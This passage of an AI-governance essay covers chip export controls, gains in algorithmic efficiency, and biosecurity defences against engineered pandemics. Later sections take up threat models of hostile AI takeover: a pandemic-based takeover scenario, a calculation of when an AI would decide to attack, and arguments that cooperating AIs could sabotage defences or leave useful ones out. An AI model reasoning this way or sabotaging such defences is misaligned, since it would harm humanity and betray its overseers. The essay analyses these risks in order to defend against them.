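*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also asks whether the controls make algorithms improve faster, because researchers with few chips have to be inventive. The usual example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models relied on the H800, a chip Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US rules. The study presents such efficient models as an adjustment to the controls.

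Scarcity probably affected which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but it is much harder to show that it made AI algorithms as a whole improve sooner. The 44-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown measured came entirely before the 2022 rules, and American companies with far better access to chips have also become much more efficient. Developers have reason to seek efficient methods even when chips are plentiful, because they can use the computing power they save to train a stronger model.

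If the controls did bring an efficient method forward, the effect would spread beyond China. Suppose DeepSeek published a technique that halved the cost of training, six months before others would have found it. American companies could use it too, and the largest would gain the most in absolute terms. A policy meant to slow one country would then have sped up AI everywhere for six months. No one has measured such an effect. Measuring it would require comparing when laboratories with and without enough chips developed particular techniques.

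### How fast algorithms improve

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with the same methods. On average *k* was 0.168, while *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

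e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result is sensitive to *k*. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that these include models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former White House adviser, called the proposed cut-off of 10²⁵ operations a burden on small developers because it is about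 a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models. Kaplan's disclosure puts most of the 2026 Claude models less than a factor of ten above that cut-off.

A threshold can also miss later stages of training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit on initial training alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own alignment risks. Anthropic proposes judging finished models by what they can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. Outside evaluators would need access to the company to make these judgments, and this approach would not reveal a secret project.

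### How long hardware controls stay useful

A LessWrong user argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Kaplan's figures weaken agreements that rely on monitoring chips. Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown, would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If efficient algorithms make small clusters dangerous, publishing the advances would help anyone with hidden chips.

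Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan wrote about *most* of the year's models, so the strongest could have used more computation. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods would cut this to about 10²⁶, which is still a large run. Whether a threshold protects anyone depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need, which nobody knows.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the protection could disappear. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, which 32,000 H100s could perform in 90 days. The table shows how long it would be until a hidden cluster could train such a model in 90 days, if its owners had the best algorithms.

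| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 1,000 hidden H100s are enough | Years until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| 4× | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 6× | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 20× | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Better inspection adds little time. With sixfold gains a year, finding every cluster of more than 100 chips, rather than only those of more than 1,000, adds about 1.3 years. If the hidden project can also replace its chips with ones that improve 1.4-fold a year, a cluster of 1,000 chips is enough after 1.6 years instead of 1.9.

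The controls could last longer because many algorithmic advances work best in very large training runs, so small hidden projects would gain less than the sixfold average. In an invented example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. Keeping new algorithms secret would also slow those projects down, but it would give up the openness intended in Plan A. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If that is right, limits on chips should slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use.

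On the central estimate, chip verification ready in 2027 could support a limit at today's level for about two years, but the same system delivered in 2030 might be too late to enforce it. Verification is therefore one of the stronger candidates for faster development. It does little to help anyone build more capable AI, so *b* in the condition *ag* > *bh* should be small, and nearly all of its value depends on when it arrives. Faster chips fail this condition because they bring dangerous AI forward and shorten the time for which any threshold works.

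## Biosecurity: earlier defences against engineered pandemics

Cleaner indoor air, better masks and faster vaccines could make advanced AI less dangerous, even though they can't make an AI system obedient. They would make it harder for people to start a pandemic with AI's help, and for a hostile AI to use one against humanity. Most of these defences don't make AI more capable, so *b* is close to zero in the break-even condition *ag* > *bh*, and the main uncertainties are how much the defences would help and whether they would arrive in time.

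Risk compensation could still offset some of the benefit. For instance, an AI company might release a model with strong biological capabilities sooner because the public is better protected.

### How much AI risk the defences could remove

Misuse by people and attack by a hostile AI need separate estimates, because a terrorist and a superintelligence would respond differently to a blocked plan. Let *M* be the risk that people destroy humanity by using AI to create a pandemic. Let *H* be the risk that a hostile AI does so with a plan that relies on a pandemic. Perfect defences would remove all of *M*, but they would remove all of *H* only if the AI had no other workable plan. If its next-best plan is *q* times as likely to succeed, the most that the defences can remove is

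*M* + (1 − *q*)*H*

Suppose the total risk from AI is 10 percentage points, of which *M* is 1 and *H* is 4. Perfect defences would remove 5 points if the AI has no alternative plan, 2 points if its next plan is three-quarters as good, and 1 point if its next plan is equally good. This split is invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real one.

The forecasts Clancy used give a rough upper limit for *M*. The biosecurity experts' figures imply a total risk of extinction from an engineered virus of about 1.4 percentage points between 2038 and 2100, and the superforecasters' figures imply about 0.01. Even if AI played a part in every such pandemic, *M* would be at most about a seventh of the 10 points Ord gives to AI. But the forecasts date from 2022, and AI has become much better at biology since, so this limit may be too low.

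*H* has no such ceiling and could in principle be most of the risk from hostile AI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, a hostile AI kills most people with engineered diseases in 2030. We can't infer from one scenario how often a takeover would depend on a pandemic.

### Which defences could also help an attacker

Jonas Sandbrink proposes delaying the ability to create pandemics until society can reliably contain them. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) is a peer-reviewed version of the paper distinguishing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, Sandbrink favours defences that work against natural, accidental and deliberate pandemics over work that protects against one kind while making another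 more likely.

The table applies this reasoning. Several of the judgments come from Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*.

| Defence | What it does | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters and disinfection | Remove or kill germs in indoor air | Hardly at all |
| Protective equipment | Stops people breathing in germs | Attackers could wear it, but so could everyone else |
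| Surveillance of human populations | Finds outbreaks early | Very little |
| Collecting viruses from animals | Tries to predict outbreaks | Could reveal viruses able to cause a pandemic |
| Screening of DNA orders | Stops suppliers from filling dangerous orders | A public list of blocked sequences would identify hazards |
| mRNA vaccines | Can be redesigned quickly for a new disease | Very little |
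| Vaccines built from altered viruses | Train the immune system | Some of the research could apply to dangerous viruses |

Air disinfection does well on Sandbrink's test because it works without anyone knowing which germ is in the room. It also meets two of Sandberg's conditions for a successful technological fix, since it acts directly on the problem and engineers can measure the result. One candidate is far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that may be safe around people. Some specialists warn that much about far-UVC is still unknown, and would also install older ultraviolet lamps that shine only near the ceiling.

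DNA screening needs some secrecy. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, wants encrypted systems that check orders without disclosing which hazards they screen for, so that screening can include hazards the public doesn't know about. The Belfer Center at Harvard has published proposals to make screening universal in the United States, verify customers' identities and require suppliers to report customers who fail the checks.

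Among vaccines, Musunuri and colleagues would favour mRNA, which works quickly and poses few risks of misuse. The US government has instead cancelled $766 million in contracts for mRNA vaccines against pandemic flu, according to KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity*. Penn Medicine's *Kennedy Cancels Nearly $500 Million in mRNA Vaccine Contracts* describes a further round of cuts.

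### DEEP VZN and the hunt for unknown viruses

In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to find animal viruses that might infect people. Washington State University was to lead the collection of more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife, according to the Lewiston Tribune (2023). The programme was looking for unknown viruses in three families, the coronaviruses and the families that include Ebola and Nipah, according to DT Next. USAID expected the results to help countries detect and prevent outbreaks. It had already run a similar programme, PREDICT, for a decade.

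Critics feared that staff could catch a virus in the field or release one from a laboratory by accident. They also feared that a public catalogue of dangerous viruses would help anyone who wanted to start a pandemic.

Esvelt put rough numbers on deliberate misuse. Suppose scientists identify one virus that could cause a pandemic, and this lets them stop it from ever spreading naturally. There are probably hundreds of such viruses in nature, so he gives this one a 1 in 100 chance of causing a natural pandemic this century. If publishing the discovery creates a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody will release the virus, we should expect about one deliberate pandemic over the same century, roughly 100 times the expected number of natural pandemics prevented.

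The 1 per cent is a guess, but the argument holds even if the guess is far off. Publication does more harm than good if the yearly chance of misuse is above 0.01 per cent, even assuming that discovery completely prevents the natural pandemic. Musunuri and colleagues cite doubts that broad surveys of animal viruses have much practical use. However, the calculation applies only to viruses that researchers have shown to be dangerous, which would probably have been a small fraction of those DEEP VZN found.

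According to the BMJ Group, whose journal investigated USAID's virus-hunting programme, DEEP VZN, two White House officials privately advised the agency's head, Samantha Power, to shut it down in December 2021. Power promised a review. Senator James Risch held up the programme's funding because, he said in *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program*, USAID lacked the controls to keep the viruses safe. In July 2023 USAID told Senate staff that it was ending the programme, citing the "relative risks and impact" of its work.

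DEEP VZN was cancelled before fieldwork began, when USAID had allocated only about a tenth of the budget, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. A director at Washington State University told the Lewiston Tribune that the project could have done a lot of good but "got tangled up in some politics". The closure is good evidence that officials came to think the programme too risky, but it doesn't show whether the programme would have caused a pandemic or prevented one.

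People outside the programme saw the danger early. Musunuri and colleagues published their warning about large virus collections in the month the programme launched, and the White House officials objected within two months. Esvelt suggests that researchers themselves overlook such dangers partly because many work in fields with no history of security problems and never think about misuse.

Sandberg describes another reason, the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several groups can act alone, the group that goes ahead tends to be the one with the most favourable view of the project. Suppose five well-meaning funders each have a 20 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The people who speed up a technology may therefore be unusually likely to have underestimated its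 dangers, even if funders in general judge risks well. Sandberg notes that the same effect helps good projects, which need only one funder to recognise their value.

### AI models that design vaccines and viruses

Musunuri and colleagues also warned that large data sets on animal viruses could help people design more dangerous ones. That concern has grown because AI models can learn from such data. A model that predicts how biological molecules behave can help people design vaccines, but some of its predictions could also help an attacker.

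Researchers already use AI to design new viruses, and Pappas reports that this work is moving faster than regulation (*Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*). Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that AI has already crossed critical thresholds in biology. He thinks that people who manage these risks have focused too much on whether AI helps novices and invested too little in defensive technology. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI*, Lloyd (2026) also wants AI's protective uses to get at least as much attention as its threats.

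Accidents may increase too. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will lead more people to attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that lack safety training. Better laboratory safety would reduce this risk and make it harder for outsiders to obtain dangerous material.

Developers can restrict the data a model learns from or the people who may use it. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, took the first approach with Evo 2, a DNA model it released in 2025. Arc excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. This makes the model less useful to attackers, but also to scientists designing vaccines against those viruses. Arc made Evo 2 free to download, so it has little control over how others train the model further.

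A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, look for suspicious behaviour and reserve some abilities for approved laboratories. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Nobody outside the company can tell how many other cases it missed.

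Restrictions can also slow work on defences. Suppose 100,000 scientists and ten would-be attackers use a model, and a filter blocks 1 per cent of the scientists and 90 per cent of the attackers. It stops nine attackers and obstructs 1,000 scientists. Exempting approved laboratories would help most of those scientists, but it would also exempt any attacker who works in one. That weakness is serious if Moulange is right that novices have had too much of the attention. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats control of biological data and AI tools as only part of a plan that includes DNA screening, outbreak detection and emergency response.

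### Buterin and the case for speeding up defences

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a general case for speeding up defences in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", a reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, according to Fortune (2023). Buterin calls his approach "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) lists four kinds of defence he wants to promote, including biodefence and sturdier physical infrastructure.

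Unlike Bostrom's principle, d/acc also takes into account who would control the defences. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) prefers technologies that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". A worldwide surveillance system might catch terrorists, but a hostile AI could take it over, whereas an air filter in a school gives nobody power over anyone else.

*Preparing for Launch*, a 2025 essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, accepts much of this argument. It argues that defensive abilities are not guaranteed to grow as fast as offensive ones, so government should pay for defences that companies have little reason to build. But it criticises the original idea of differential technological development for considering only the risks of new technologies and neglecting the people whom faster medical progress could save.

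The essay also treats biology differently from computer security, where speeding up defences may be enough because software developers can deploy an AI-made defence quickly. Parts of biosecurity seem to favour the attacker, and far-UVC and new vaccines would reach people slowly compared with how fast the worst pandemics spread. IFP therefore also wants to limit access to dangerous capabilities, especially through DNA screening.

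Buterin's response to *AI 2027* is about hostile AI. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though the same technology is supposed to cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

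He estimates that better air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, that would be a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, as with measles, that number falls to 0.83 and the outbreak dies out. These factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each defence works as well alongside the others as it does alone.

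Buterin thinks a good chance of failure could deter an AI that already has a lot to lose from starting such a war, though he doesn't claim that humanity would win easily. Suppose an AI values its present position at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at zero. It will attack only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent, so defences that lower the chance from 90 to 50 per cent would prevent the attack. The same defences would not deter an AI that values its present position at 10 because it expects its developers to replace it soon.

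### A superior AI could choose another plan

In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular plan, including a biological attack. But he argues that a more capable AI might think of a plan nobody had prepared for, or sabotage the defences. He fears a lead of six months could be decisive. In the deterrence example, the AI would still attack if it had another plan with a 70 per cent chance of success.

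Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added that Buterin relies on defences that AI would have to invent. If all the best systems were hostile and cooperating, they could fail to produce the defences that mattered, or produce poor ones. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve, thought the developers could catch them by asking human experts for their own list of promising defences and investigating any good idea the AI had left out. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, because an AI could run many impressive but useless projects, and people would not agree on whether the omissions were suspicious.

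Demski's objection is weaker against equipment that people install before such an AI exists. A simple air filter, for example, has no software to hack. This is a reason to speed up plain, existing technology rather than wait for the wearable devices Buterin imagines, which would make new medicines inside the body. This argument doesn't address Kokotajlo's point about other plans, which is why the formula includes the factor (1 − *q*).

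Neither reply does much to weaken the case for protecting people from human misuse. Terrorists have fewer alternatives than a superintelligence and can't sabotage every laboratory working on a defence. The strongest objection to this case is from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who observed that society seldom builds defences in advance. Even covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in them.

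### What could be ready in time

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Someone who accepts these forecasts has one or two years to prepare. Buterin expects powerful AI to take longer, and Kokotajlo agrees that longer timelines would leave more time to build defences.

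Vaccines for a new disease can't be ready in advance, so what matters most is how quickly they can be developed after an outbreak. Designing an mRNA vaccine takes hours once scientists know the germ's genetic sequence, according to War on the Rocks (2026). But developing one during the covid-19 pandemic took nine months, which IFP describes as more than ten times the normal speed. CFG's plan for the European Union, *Reinforcing biosecurity*, predicts that advances in DNA synthesis will make vaccine development faster. Esvelt points out that the Omicron variant, which started on another continent, infected over a quarter of Americans within 100 days of its discovery. Vaccines could therefore save many lives later in a pandemic, but other defences have to slow the first wave.

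Air disinfection could do that, but most of its benefit comes late in the roll-out. The table uses Buterin's guess that treated air cuts transmission to a quarter. The middle column assumes no other defence and a disease like the original covid-19, where each case causes about three others. The right-hand column is for a disease like measles, with Buterin's other two defences already in place. An outbreak shrinks only when the number in the table is below 1.

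| Share of transmission that would occur in treated spaces | New cases per case, covid-like disease | New cases per case, measles-like disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Air treatment alone would have to cover about 89 per cent of transmission to stop the covid-like disease. No country has tried anything close to this, and equipping that many homes, schools and workplaces would probably take many years. Partial coverage would still slow the spread and leave more time to respond. At 50 per cent coverage, one case would lead to about 23 new cases in the fifth round of infection, compared with 243 without treatment.

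DNA screening and protective equipment are the best candidates for the next two years. Screening software already exists, and DNA suppliers would have to act rather than millions of building owners. The main obstacle is passing and enforcing a law. Screening will need new methods as laboratories buy their own DNA printers. Governments can buy masks and respirators now and store them until an emergency, although people then have to wear them properly. Early-warning networks could cover major airports and cities within the same two years, but probably not the whole world.

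IFP suggests handing out protective equipment and expanding sewage testing for new germs when new AI models show signs of dangerous biological skills. Waiting for such signs works for defences that take weeks or months to deploy. IFP also warns against acting too early, giving the example of software verification, which it expected AI to make much cheaper. Waiting makes less sense for lamps that disinfect air, because AI may improve them quickly but electricians still have to install them. If a city needs eight years to equip its buildings and dangerous AI is ten years away, it can wait two years. If dangerous AI is two years away, the city should start with hospitals, public transport and other crowded places, where each lamp prevents the most infections.
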